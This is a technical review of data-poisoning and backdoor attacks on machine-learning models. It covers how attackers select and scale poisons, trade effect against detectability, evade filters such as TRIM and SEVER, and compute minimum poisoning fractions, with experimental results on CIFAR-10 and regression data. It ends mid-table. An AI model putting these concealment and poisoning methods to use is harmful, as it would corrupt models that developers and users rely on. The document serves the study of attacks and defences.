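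A different rule applies when the attacker has a complete target model in mind, meaning a set of parameters where training should end. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack a world model. They alter the recorded next states that disagree most with the target model's predictions, and the attack was weaker on a simulated walking task when they chose at random. The mathematics of squared error suggests why. If the world model in training predicts $P_\psi(s, a)$ for state $s$ and action $a$, and the attacker replaces the recorded next state $s'$ with $\tilde{s}'$, the gradient for that example changes by

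$$-2\, J^\top (\tilde{s}' - s'), \qquad J = \frac{\partial P_\psi(s, a)}{\partial \psi}$$

Replacing a record with the target model's prediction can change the gradient more when the two disagree more, and changes nothing when they already agree. A record that disagrees would also pull training away from the attacker's target if left unaltered, so altering it removes some resistance to the attack.

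Ranking by gradient norm requires the attacker to have a trained surrogate, and ranking by disagreement requires the target model as well. The rules may also differ in how easily a defender can find the poisoned examples. A defender who sorts the training data by loss will reach the hard examples first, whether or not they have been altered. But every large dataset also contains naturally odd images, so a poisoned image may stand out less among them. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* argues that current selection methods overlook their effect on stealth, so there is little evidence on which of these effects matters more.

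### Hard limits and penalties

The perturbation bound ε and the poisoning fraction are hard limits, so the attacker discards any change that exceeds either one, however effective it would be. Within these limits, larger changes carry no extra penalty, so a poison that alters every pixel by the full ε is treated as no worse than one that alters a single pixel by 1.

The alternative is to subtract a cost from the attacker's objective. If $E(\Delta)$ measures the effect of the changes $\Delta$ and $R(\Delta)$ how conspicuous they are, the attacker maximises

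$$E(\Delta) - \lambda R(\Delta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much effect the attacker will give up for a given reduction in $R$. Any change is allowed, but a conspicuous one is worthwhile only if it adds enough effect to outweigh the increase in $R$.

For a single altered number, a penalty and a hard limit can be equivalent. Suppose a change of $\delta$ has an effect of $a\delta$ and a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$, weighted by $\lambda$. The best change is then $\delta = a/\lambda$, which a hard limit of $a/\lambda$ would also produce. With many examples the results differ. A hard limit moves every useful value to ε, while the penalty changes each example in proportion to its own $a$, the effect per unit of change.

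Attackers can limit how many records they alter and also control the size of each change. Hu and colleagues cap the fraction of altered records and add a penalty that draws the size of each change toward the clean model's ordinary prediction error. The penalty favours changes that look like normal error over the smallest possible ones.

### How a small bound limits the gradient

A first-order expansion explains why the bound matters so much. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient that an image $x$ contributes to training, with its label fixed. For a small change $\Delta$,

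$$g(x + \Delta) \approx g(x) + M\Delta, \qquad M = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

The matrix $M$ has a row for each parameter and a column for each pixel value, and records how strongly each pixel affects each component of the gradient. Now let $u$ be the vector of length 1 in the direction of the adversarial gradient. The part of the poison's gradient that helps the attacker is

$$u \cdot g(x + \Delta) \approx u \cdot g(x) + (M^\top u) \cdot \Delta$$

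The attacker controls only the last term. If no entry of $\Delta$ may exceed ε, that term can be at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_j \big|(M^\top u)_j\big|$$

and it reaches this value when every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in $M^\top u$. To first order, halving ε therefore halves what the attacker can add to the gradient, as in the two-parameter example.

The expansion also predicts that poisons will use almost the whole allowance, which matches published measurements of another optimised attack. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the changes that ten backdoor attacks make to images. These include Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises a faint pattern rather than matching gradients. The largest change in its CIFAR-10 training images was 16 brightness steps. The reported total change works out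 to an average of 15.6 steps per value, so nearly every value was at the bound.

Adding poisons can make up for smaller changes. If $S$ is the average of the sum above over $P$ poisons, their combined contribution is about

$$P\,\varepsilon\,S$$

so 500 poisons at ε = 8 should push as hard as 250 at ε = 16. In practice the exchange is less favourable. In the 2021 experiments of Souri and colleagues, 250 poisons at ε = 16 succeeded 72% of the time and 500 at ε = 8 only 37%. One likely reason is that they picked the images with the largest gradients first, which made the second 250 less useful than the first. The expansion also ignores curvature, and a success rate need not rise in proportion to the push.

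Whether an attacker should use more poisons depends on how much they help a defender find the others. Suppose a defender has a method that recognises each poison with 1% probability, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least two is 71% with 250 poisons and 96% with 500. Two can be enough to defeat the attack, since the defence in *SAGE* searches for the rest using two confirmed poisons and 20 images known to be clean.

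This calculation keeps the chance of detecting each poison at 1%, but smaller changes should be harder to recognise. If halving ε also halves that chance, doubling the number of poisons leaves the expected number found unchanged. The attacker gains only if the chance of detection falls faster than ε. We can't tell whether it does from the bound alone, because detection depends on the defender's test.

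### Four meanings of stealth

Fendley and colleagues define "input stealthiness" as how well poisoned data avoids detection by a program or a human reviewer, and "model stealthiness" as how well the trained model does. Input stealthiness covers several tests, and a poison can pass some and fail others.

One test is whether a person notices the poisons. The share of poisons that reviewers flag should be compared with the share of clean examples they flag, since a reviewer who flags everything catches every poison. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, ran the largest such trial in this literature's recent defence papers, with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and had three annotators check each set. The annotators missed about 8% of the images with flipped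 labels, but more than 86% of those with only altered pixels. They also flagged 9% of the clean images, so their detection rate for altered pixels, at most 14%, was only slightly higher than their false-alarm rate.

The images in that trial were only 32 pixels square, and Zeng and colleagues left open how well people would do with larger ones. In 2026, *SAGE* still relied on the 86% figure. Souri and colleagues were less confident that human inspection would fail. They pointed to earlier evidence that people can recognise altered images effectively, so they ran tests with bounds below the customary 16.

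Another test is whether a poison is a statistical outlier. This means that it lies far from other examples, usually those with the same label, in some representation $\phi$. A simple score is

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average of $\phi$ over class $y$. The answer depends heavily on $\phi$. It may be the raw pixels, or the features from a late layer of a network, and an image can be ordinary in one and extreme in the other. With raw pixels this score did no better than random selection at avoiding two of the clean-label attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried.

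A defender can also measure how surprising an example is under a trusted reference model. The score is the model's loss on the recorded training target or, when the target is a number or a state, the residual. This score can disagree with a check for outliers. Suppose clean data follow the line $y = 0.8x$ with normal noise of standard deviation 1.2, and $x$ runs from −5 to 5. The point (50, 40) is far from all the other data, so a check on the range of values would stop it, but its residual is zero. The point (0, 3) would pass the range check because its $x$ and $y$ are both ordinary, but its residual is 2.5 standard deviations, so a check on residuals would stop it.

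The remaining test is whether the poisoned model behaves normally, meaning that its accuracy on clean data stays within the variation expected between training runs. Targeted and backdoor attacks usually pass this test, but the model's internals may still be abnormal. Some defences look for network channels that respond unusually strongly to a trigger or have unusual influence on the output.

### Passing one test and failing another

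Tajalli and colleagues compared the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in images and in a network's features and parameters, using four image datasets and three network designs. Gradient matching is not one of the ten, but the comparison shows that stealth in one of these places is a poor guide to stealth in another. They summarise the results by type of attack as follows.

| Type of attack | Trace in the image | Trace in the features | Trace in the parameters |
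|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch or blended image | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Trigger designed to be invisible | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Designed to blend in with clean features | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or edits the model | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

BppAttack, which slightly coarsens an image's colours, made the smallest change of all ten attacks on CIFAR-10 by most of the image measures. Tajalli and colleagues also computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are more clearly separated. Poisoned and clean images scored 0.50 in the features of the trained network, almost the same as the 0.51 for BadNets, which pastes on a visible patch. In both cases the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and accuracy on clean images was within half a percentage point of a clean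 model's. A person looking at the images or an engineer watching the accuracy would have missed BppAttack, but a program that clusters features could probably have detected it.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about BppAttack and another attack with an invisible trigger. It also found that defences that examine a network's parameters could easily weaken attacks designed to be stealthy in both images and features.

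Although correct labels are supposed to make an attack inconspicuous, clean-label attacks have a high image score, partly because an attacker who cannot change labels has to change the pixels more. The score also depends partly on when Tajalli and colleagues measured the change. Narcissus uses a stronger trigger after deployment than in training, so its training images are closer to the originals than its triggered test images are.

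Even among measures of pixel change, an attack can be small by one and large by another. BadNets changes very few pixels, so its total change was the smallest of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10. But it changes those pixels by up to 81% of the brightness range, which is more than any ordinary value of ε allows.

Low scores can also mean that the attack failed. With 0.3% of the data poisoned on Tiny ImageNet, BppAttack caused almost no measurable shift in the features, but it succeeded less than 5% of the time. At 5% poisoned, it succeeded 98% of the time and the shift was nearly 30 times as large. Tajalli and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting any measure of stealth without the success rate.

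### Effectiveness and detectability as competing objectives

Most attackers set a limit on the change in advance, then do as much damage as it allows. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) instead studies the trade-off between damage and detectability. Its attacks aim to raise the error on all predictions of regression models, which predict a number rather than a class. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and may alter both the inputs and the recorded outcomes of the poisoned examples.

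They prefer a penalty to a hard limit because an attacker rarely knows where a defence draws its line. Even with that knowledge, the region of rejected points can be too complicated to use as a constraint. Their attacker chooses the poisons $D_p$ to maximise

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{val}}, w^\star) - (1 - \alpha)\, R(D_p)$$

where $w^\star$ are the parameters that training on the poisoned data produces and $D_{\text{val}}$ is a clean validation set. The first term is the damage and $R$ is the risk of detection. With $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values give more weight to concealment. (Hu and colleagues use the same letter the other way round, with a higher α for more stealth.) Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do not use gradient matching. They differentiate back through a shortened training run, as in the earlier work by Muñoz-González.

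#### The risk function

For $R$, they take the regression line fitted to clean data and shift it up and down by σ, the standard deviation of the clean residuals. The risk is the poisons' loss relative to the upper line multiplied by their loss relative to the lower one. For a single poison with a signed residual $r$ from the clean line, this comes to

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

The paper describes the function as penalising points near the edges of the band between the two lines, but the formula gives those points the lowest risk. The risk is 0 at $r = \pm\sigma$, $\sigma^4/4$ on the clean line and $16\sigma^4$ at three standard deviations. An attacker who minimises this risk puts each poison about one standard deviation from the line, where it has some influence on the fit but is hard to tell from a noisy measurement. If the noise is normal, nearly a third of the genuine points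 are farther from the line than that.

As a simplified case, suppose a fraction $f$ of the data are poisons, all exactly σ above the clean line, with inputs spread like those of the clean data. Least squares then raises the line by $f\sigma$, which is a hundredth of the noise at 1% poisoned and a fifth at 20%. An attacker who chooses the inputs well can also tilt the line and do more harm, but the example shows why an attack of this kind needs many poisons and can do more damage when the data are noisy.

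Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested poisoning fractions up to 45%, far above the 1% or less that is usual for images. They argue that such fractions are realistic when data come from sensors, because many devices share the same vulnerability and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise others with little extra effort. The attacker may also prefer many small changes to a few large ones.

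#### Sweeping the weight

Lowering α from 1 to 0 should move the poisons gradually from far outside the clean data to inside it, but in an initial test on artificial data they jumped from outliers at α = 1 to inliers at 0.6. This happened because the risk term was much larger than the damage term and dominated the sum. The researchers made the transition smooth by rescaling both terms. They divided the risk by the highest value it reached in an attack with α = 1, and the damage by the validation loss just before each new batch of poisons.

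They then ran the attack at α = 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 examples. For each weight, they plotted the test error of an undefended model against the poisoning fraction, averaged over ten random splits of the data. Test error was higher at higher α, so concealment made the attack less effective. Small neural networks, tested on the loan and heart data, showed the same ordering and had larger errors than linear models.

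#### The defences

The picture changed once the victim used a defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured the percentage by which each defence reduced the test error relative to no defence. A negative figure means that the victim would have done better without it. The main comparison covered three methods:

- TRIM repeatedly fits the model and keeps only the points with the smallest errors.
- Huber regression keeps every point but gives large errors less weight.
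- SEVER removes points whose gradients stand out from the rest.

Defences helped against the unconcealed attack (α = 1) mainly when the poisoning fraction was low, for example below 15%. Most of them made the model worse against the most concealed attack (α = 0.1). TRIM and SEVER rely on poisons having unusually large errors or gradients. When the poisons sit inside the normal spread, genuine points have the largest errors, so TRIM removes those instead. In one artificial example, it rejected several genuine points and none of the poisons. Large numbers of poisons also pull the fitted line toward themselves until their errors are smaller than those of the clean data. In another example, TRIM began to fail when around 24% of the data was poisoned, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of poisons.

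The experimental settings probably exaggerate how harmful the defences are. Several defences require the number of points to reject to be set in advance, and the researchers set it at 40% of the dataset throughout, to suit the heaviest attacks. When only 5% of the dataset is poisoned, a defence with that setting discards genuine points amounting to at least 35% of the dataset, even if it finds every poison. The best-hidden attacks also do the least damage, so the harm from discarding good data is larger in comparison. There is good evidence that filtering by error misses poisons with ordinary errors, but it is much less clear how much worse than no defence such a filter would be in practice if it were set to reject fewer points.

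Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear model, which gives a range of uncertainty for every prediction, and rejects points according to where they fall in that range. It needs no estimate of the number of poisons. The range widens as poisons increase the spread of the data, so the defence doesn't keep rejecting a fixed share of points. BayesClean did better than most alternatives, including against concealed attacks, once poisons made up more than 20–30% of the data, and was competitive below that. The experiments used a strict cut-off of half a standard deviation of the predictive range, which must also have removed many genuine points. DUTI, which uses a small trusted dataset to look for suspicious points, also did well except on the Boston data.

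### Whether ε measures detectability

The regression attack defines its risk of detection by a model's errors, because the defences examine those errors, while image attacks define theirs by changes to pixels. Limiting pixel changes keeps the labels plausible, but it is a less reliable way to keep people from noticing the changes, since the same change can be obvious on a clear sky and invisible on grass. The evidence in *SAGE* suggests that the limit's value against automated detection depends on the detector.

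That paper tested gradient matching on CIFAR-10 at three bounds, with 500 poisons and 20 trials each. The table gives the average number of poisons found by three defences. Deep k-NN compares an image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space, and EPIC discards images whose gradients are isolated from the others.

| ε | Attack success without a defence | Found by Deep k-NN | Found by EPIC | Found by *SAGE* |
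|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 19 | 58 | 482 |
| 16 | 95% | 39 | 60 | 480 |
| 22 | 100% | 56 | 57 | 496 |

A tighter bound made the attack weaker, as the first-order argument predicts, though with 20 trials the gap between 75% and 95% is only four successes. It made the poisons harder to detect only for Deep k-NN. EPIC found about the same number at every bound. That number is poor given that EPIC discarded around 40% of the dataset, since discarding that many images at random would have caught about 200 poisons. The *SAGE* defence found nearly all of them even at ε = 8. It has the advantage of two confirmed poisons to compare against, and what the poisons have in common evidently remains when ε is reduced.

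These counts also bear on the trade-off between making larger changes and using more poisons. The number of poisons that Deep k-NN found is almost exactly proportional to ε. If its detection rate did not depend on the number of poisons, an attacker who halved ε and doubled the number of poisons would have about as many found as before. *SAGE* would find twice as many of this attacker's poisons.

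## How much data must be poisoned to reach a given model

Most of the attackers described so far lower a loss and accept whatever model training produces. Others start with a target model that already behaves as they want, then look for poisons that make training produce it. Some targets have a minimum poisoning fraction, below which no set of poisons works, however conspicuous the poisons are.

### When the gradients cancel

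Gradient descent comes to rest only where the gradient of the whole training loss is zero. At the attacker's target model $\theta^*$, the clean data usually have a nonzero gradient, so they pull training away. The poisons have to supply an equal and opposite pull. In terms of the poisoning fraction $f$ and the two average gradients, the condition is

$$(1 - f)\, g_{\text{clean}}(\theta^*) + f\, g_{\text{poison}}(\theta^*) = 0$$

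*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) defines a target model as reachable if some permitted set of poisons satisfies this equation. Gradient matching only needs the two gradients to point in suitable directions, whereas the equation also requires their lengths to balance.

A model with one parameter shows why an attacker needs a minimum amount of poisoned data. Suppose the model predicts the same temperature $\theta$ for every day. For a reading $y$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$ and its gradient is $\theta - y$. The clean readings average 20 degrees, and the attacker wants the model to predict 21. At $\theta = 21$ the average clean gradient is 1, so training on clean data would lower the prediction toward 20.

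A poison with a reading above 21 has a negative gradient. If the victim's software rejects anything above 30 degrees, a poison's gradient can be at most 9 in size. The pulls balance when $(1 - f) \times 1 = f \times 9$, which gives $f = 10\%$. A direct check agrees, since 900 readings that average 20 and 100 readings of 30 have an average of 21. In general, if the clean gradient has size $c$ and a poison can oppose it with at most $B$, the minimum is

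$$f_{\min} = \frac{c}{c + B}$$

| Highest reading accepted | Largest opposing gradient | Minimum poisoning fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 4 | 20% |
| 30 | 9 | 10% |
| 120 | 99 | 1% |

If the readings have no limit, there is no minimum fraction. A single reading of 1,020 degrees among 1,000 readings would be enough. Lu and colleagues prove the same for linear regression with squared error. An attacker who can choose inputs and outcomes freely can reach any target model with any positive fraction of poisoned data. On artificial data, their attack reached its target at every fraction they tested, but the poisons lay farther from the clean data as the fraction fell. For models of this kind, the minimum depends entirely on how extreme a poison can be before the victim rejects it.

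### Why classifiers need a minimum fraction

Classifiers can have a minimum even when the attacker may use any input at all. Lu and colleagues show this for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Write the labels as $y = \pm 1$ and let $m = y\,(\theta^* \cdot x)$ be the margin, which is positive when the target model classifies the example correctly and larger when it is more confident. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the inner product of the target parameters with one example's gradient is

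$$\theta^* \cdot g = -\frac{m}{1 + e^{m}}$$

This number can be arbitrarily large for a badly misclassified example, but it never falls below about −0.278, its value at a margin of 1.28. At smaller positive margins, the factor $m$ keeps the product small in magnitude. At larger margins, the gradient shrinks because the model already fits the example well.

Now take the inner product of the cancellation equation with $\theta^*$, and write $s$ for the clean data's part, $\theta^* \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$. If $s$ is positive, the poisons must contribute a negative amount, and each can contribute at most 0.278. The minimum poisoning fraction is therefore

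$$f_{\min} = \frac{s}{s + 0.278}$$

Lu and colleagues count poisons relative to the clean data instead of the whole training set, so a ratio of 1 means one poison for every clean example, or $f = 50\%$. The threshold ratio, which they call τ, is about $3.6\,s$. If $s$ is negative, any positive fraction is enough.

The threshold is exact when the model is a linear classifier with two classes, training ends where the gradient is zero, $s$ is not zero, and the attacker can use any input. If the attacker's inputs are restricted, the formula still gives a lower bound, but the true minimum may be higher.

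If a target model misclassifies every clean example with a margin of −1, then $s$ is 0.73 and poison must make up 72% of the training data. For a second model that makes the same mistakes with a margin of only −0.01, $s$ is 0.005 and 1.8% is enough. The second model is barely confident in its errors, so the clean data pull against it only weakly.

The low figure still requires poisons with a margin of 1.28 under the second model, 128 times the clean margins. Such poisons lie far outside the clean data and would be easy to detect. If the victim rejected any point with a larger margin than the clean data, poisons would have to make up just over half of the training set.

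*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) had earlier derived a lower limit by comparing losses. The target model must have a lower total loss on the poisoned dataset than any other model. Some other model usually has a lower loss on the clean data, so the poisoned points have to make up the difference, and each can contribute only a limited amount. If there are too few, some other model will always have a lower total loss, and training will produce that model instead of the target. According to Lu and colleagues, this limit can be hard to compute even for logistic regression, while their own limit takes one inner product and no training.

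*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows that, for certain convex models, an attacker can achieve with two distinct poisoned examples anything a larger set could. But the attacker may have to repeat those two many times, so the fraction of the training data that must be poisoned doesn't shrink. A defender can also easily find large numbers of identical examples.

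#### More classes and deep networks

With more than two classes, Lu and colleagues' formula gives only a lower bound on the poisoned fraction needed to reach the target, so a fraction above the bound might still fail. The largest pull of a poison rises with the number of classes. It is about four times as large for ten classes as for two, so the bound is correspondingly lower.

For a neural network, the formula comes from applying the same argument to the last layer only. To reach an exact set of parameters, the poisons would have to cancel the gradient in every layer at once, so the true minimum amount of poisoned data may be much higher than the formula gives.

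### The gradient-canceling attack

Lu and colleagues investigated why attacks meant to ruin overall accuracy had so little effect on neural networks. TGDA, one of the best at the time, added poisons equal to 3% of the clean data and lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 percentage points. Changing a network's parameters directly could do far more damage with a change of similar size. Either the poisons were badly optimised or data poisoning could not reach such parameters.

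Their attack, gradient canceling, starts with a target model made by overwriting parameters in this way. The attacker computes the clean data's average gradient at the target once, and it stays fixed. The attacker then takes some training images as poisons and adjusts their pixels, keeping the labels, to bring the combined gradient of clean and poisoned data as close to zero as possible:

$$\min_{\text{poisons}}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert (1 - f)\, g_{\text{clean}}(\theta^*) + f\, g_{\text{poison}}(\theta^*) \big\rVert^2$$

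(The paper divides the expression inside by $1 - f$, which doesn't affect the solution.) The victim then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker crafts the poisons only once, but needs the clean training data and the victim's architecture.

#### How well the threshold predicted the results

The prediction was most accurate in the simplest case. On an artificial dataset with two input values, Lu and colleagues chose target models that misclassified everything. The attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% when the poisoning fraction was at or above the threshold, but not when it was below. Logistic regression on ten-dimensional data and on two handwritten digits gave similar results, although the attack tended to need somewhat more poisoned data than the threshold as the number of dimensions grew, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation.

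The next table gives their results for models with ten or more classes. Poisoning fractions have been converted to shares of the whole training set, and drops are in percentage points of test accuracy. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Model and data | Drop in the target model | Estimated threshold | Drop at 2.9% poisoned | Drop at 9.1% | Drop at 50% | Drop at the threshold |
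|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 53% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.0 | 71% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 49% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 56% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 52% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 |

At the threshold, every model lost nearly as much accuracy as its target. Separate runs used as many poisons as clean examples, which was still below the estimated thresholds for their targets. In those runs, the combined gradient levelled off before reaching zero. The theory predicts this, though an optimiser can also get stuck for other reasons.

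The thresholds in the table are estimates, not proved minimums. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the constant for two classes because that constant matched the experiments better. With the constant for ten classes, the proved minimum for the ResNet-18 target is about 25% of the training set, not the estimated 56%.

The table also shows that an attacker can do most of the damage well below the threshold. With 9.1% of the data poisoned, logistic regression had already lost 63.8 of the 70.9 points. The threshold is the amount of poisoned data needed to reach one exact set of parameters, but a model can be nearly as bad with parameters well short of those.

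Gradient matching, adapted to the same goal, was much weaker. With 9.1% of the training data poisoned, it lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 16.4 for gradient canceling. Geiping and colleagues designed gradient matching to attack a single target example, and this result is little evidence of its strength in that setting.

Lu and colleagues added poisons to an intact training set, whereas many attackers alter existing examples. When the researchers instead replaced clean examples with poisons equal to 3% of the clean data, the MNIST results changed by less than 0.3 points.

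#### The effect of keeping pixels in range

The poisons behind these results could have pixel values outside the range of the clean data, which a simple check would catch. Lu and colleagues also tested poisons clipped to the clean range. With 9.1% of the data poisoned, clipping reduced the drop for logistic regression from 63.8 to 26.8 points, and for the convolutional network from 20.1 to 12.5.

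The clipped poisons were also harder to filter out. With 2.9% of the data poisoned, the gradient-based filter SEVER restored 10 of the 22.8 points that logistic regression had lost to the more conspicuous unclipped attack, but only 1.6 of the 11.3 points lost to the clipped one. After filtering, the losses were 12.8 and 9.7 points, so SEVER had removed most of the unclipped attack's advantage.

### Sending data instead of gradients

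Earlier theoretical work had proved that, for convex models, data poisoning is equivalent to submitting arbitrary gradients in distributed training. But nobody knew how much weaker an attack on a neural network would be if the attacker could only poison data.

#### Reconstructing data from a malicious gradient

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, first posted in 2024 and published in December 2025, compared an attacker who submits gradients with one who submits images, giving both the same opportunities. At every training step, each attacker sees the model's current parameters and adds to the batch. Neither sees the rest of the batch, but both have a separate set of similar images from which to estimate its gradient. The attacker who submits images chooses a malicious gradient and searches for images whose gradient is as close to it as possible. This search resembles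 reconstructing private images from gradients, except that there may be no image with the desired gradient.

The researchers tried three malicious gradients. The first reverses the direction of training, and the second is meant to stall it by making the combined gradient perpendicular to the clean one. The third, called Little is Enough, shifts each component of the average clean gradient by a multiple of that component's normal spread. Its inventors designed it to get past defences that discard unusual gradients.

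The victim was a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with four runs per setting. When the attacker could submit any gradient, controlling 1% of each batch was enough to hold accuracy at about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. This held for all three gradients and for both training methods, plain gradient descent and Adam, which rescales each update.

Poisoned images did less damage. With plain gradient descent and 1% poisons, the Little is Enough attack made training diverge in three of the four runs, while the other two attacks at most slowed it slightly. With Adam, none of the data attacks made the network useless. At 1% poisons, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to about 66.4%. At 20%, it fell to between 61% and 63%, and the network took 17 to 34 epochs to reach its best result instead of 4.

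The images needed valid pixel values but could otherwise look like anything and carry any label. The attack was weaker when each poisoned image had to stay close to a real one, and stopping training early also limited the damage. The result is best read as a worst case, since a poisoner who uploads images to the web cannot watch the model and send new ones at every step. The paper calls an attacker who can do this impractical for now.

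#### Changing only the labels

In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) restricted the attacker further, to changing the labels of some examples without altering the inputs. With ten classes, this gives the attacker only nine alternative gradients per example.

For a linear classifier the best choice is easy to calculate. If $\Delta$ is the gradient of the clean batch, and $\Delta_c$ its part for class $c$, then changing an example's label from $y$ to $c$ changes the inner product of the batch gradient with $\Delta$ in proportion to

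$$(\Delta_y - \Delta_c) \cdot x$$

The attacker wants this value to be as negative as possible, so they relabel the examples with the lowest values. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this rule is the best possible at each step, though it may not be the best over a whole training run. In another version, the attacker steers toward a target model, such as one trained to label each digit as the next one.

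The experiments used logistic regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained for 200 epochs, with results averaged over six runs. With ten classes, changing 5% of the labels lowered test accuracy by 10–19%. Like the previous attacker, this one sees the current parameters and chooses new label changes throughout training, so the 5% limit applies to each round and the mislabelled examples can differ between rounds.

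An expanded version of the paper also tests a small neural network and servers that combine gradients by a median or a trimmed mean, both of which limit the influence of outliers. In these tests, the damage approached that of the Little is Enough attack with arbitrary gradients. For the same number of changed labels, an attacker did more harm by choosing them from a larger part of the data.

The attack was also hard to detect by the size of its gradients. When the victim had normalised the inputs, the attacker's average gradient was at most 3% longer than an honest participant's. A reviewer who compared images with labels would have a better chance of detecting it, since the changed labels are wrong.

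### Exact targets and acceptable outcomes

The experiments with gradient canceling, reconstructed images and changed labels all measure general damage to accuracy, not how much data an attacker needs to change the prediction for a single target example. Xu and colleagues have since used Lu and colleagues' threshold to build difficulty scores for single examples.

The minimum amount of poisoned data needed to reach one exact set of parameters can be much more than an attacker needs, because many other sets may work just as well. Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean training points, where ordinary training ends at parameters $w$ and the attacker's target is $2w$. Doubling the parameters of a linear classifier makes it more confident but doesn't change its predictions. The attacker must add two poisoned points to the three clean ones to reach $2w$, but needs none to reach $w$.

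The same applied on MNIST, where halving the parameters of the logistic regression target left its accuracy unchanged but lowered the threshold from 53% of the training set to 35%. With only 2.9% poisoned, the drop in accuracy rose from 23 to 44 points. The relevant threshold is the lowest among all the models that would satisfy the attacker, and nobody can list all of those for a deep network. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* partly allows for this with a second limit, which covers models close to the target. Hu and colleagues' attack on world models also doesn't require training to end at exactly the target parameters.

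For a single target example, the minimum amount of poisoned data can be close to zero. A large network can often fit all its clean training data and still misclassify one particular image of an otter. At such parameters the clean gradient is close to zero, so the poisons have very little to cancel. In the one-parameter formula, a clean gradient of 0.01 and a largest poison gradient of 9 give a minimum of about 0.1%. It is still difficult to make training end at those parameters rather than at others that fit the clean data equally well and classify the otter correctly. The cancellation condition doesn't determine which of these parameters training reaches.

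If a model's loss is strictly convex, it has only one stationary point, so training will reach the target once the gradients cancel there. A deep network has many stationary points, and poisons that cancel the clean gradient at one of them may have no effect if training never comes near it. A few poisons early in training may also decide which one it approaches. Victims often stop after a fixed number of epochs, before the gradient reaches zero, so the final parameters need not satisfy the cancellation condition. Some backdoors in language models have also needed a nearly constant number of poisons as the training data grew, whereas a fixed minimum fraction would require more poisons for larger datasets.

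## Results in image classification

In theory, an attacker may need very little poisoned data to change a single prediction, so researchers need experiments to find out how much is enough. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, where a poisoning fraction of 1% means 500 altered images. At that fraction, reported average success rates for gradient matching range from below 40% to 100%. Differences in the perturbation bound ε explain part of this range, and the choice of target examples also has a large effect.

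### The original trials

An attack's measured success rate depends partly on luck, because some target examples are easier to attack than others and the same poisons can succeed in one training run and fail in the next. Earlier papers often tested a few chosen pairs of classes, such as birds and dogs, which can give a misleading average.

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random, each with its own target example, images to poison and label the attacker wanted the target to receive. For each case they computed one set of poisons and trained eight new victim networks on the poisoned data, so a typical CIFAR-10 result is an average over 80 victims. They counted a trial as a success only if the victim gave the target the attacker's label. They tuned the attack on cases other than those they reported.

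With ε = 16 and 1% of the data poisoned, 90% of the ResNet-18 victims gave the target image the attacker's label, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 percentage points. In the same comparison, MetaPoison succeeded 43% of the time and the feature-collision objective from Poison Frogs, 1%.

The paper also reports a 45% success rate for ResNet-18 on a public benchmark with 100 fixed cases. The attacker again poisons 1% of CIFAR-10, but the bound is ε = 8. None of the four older attacks listed for the benchmark exceeded 4% on any network.

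The 90% and 45% success rates come from different sets of target examples, so halving ε does not by itself explain the gap. The 2026 tests in *SAGE* kept the set-up fixed, and halving ε lowered success only from 95% to 75%. That 75% is far above the 45% from 2020 for the same dataset, fraction and bound. The researchers ran only 20 trials, but chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap, so the choice of cases or the details of training probably contributed.

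On the benchmark, Geiping and colleagues also tested whether poisons work on architectures other than the surrogate's.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
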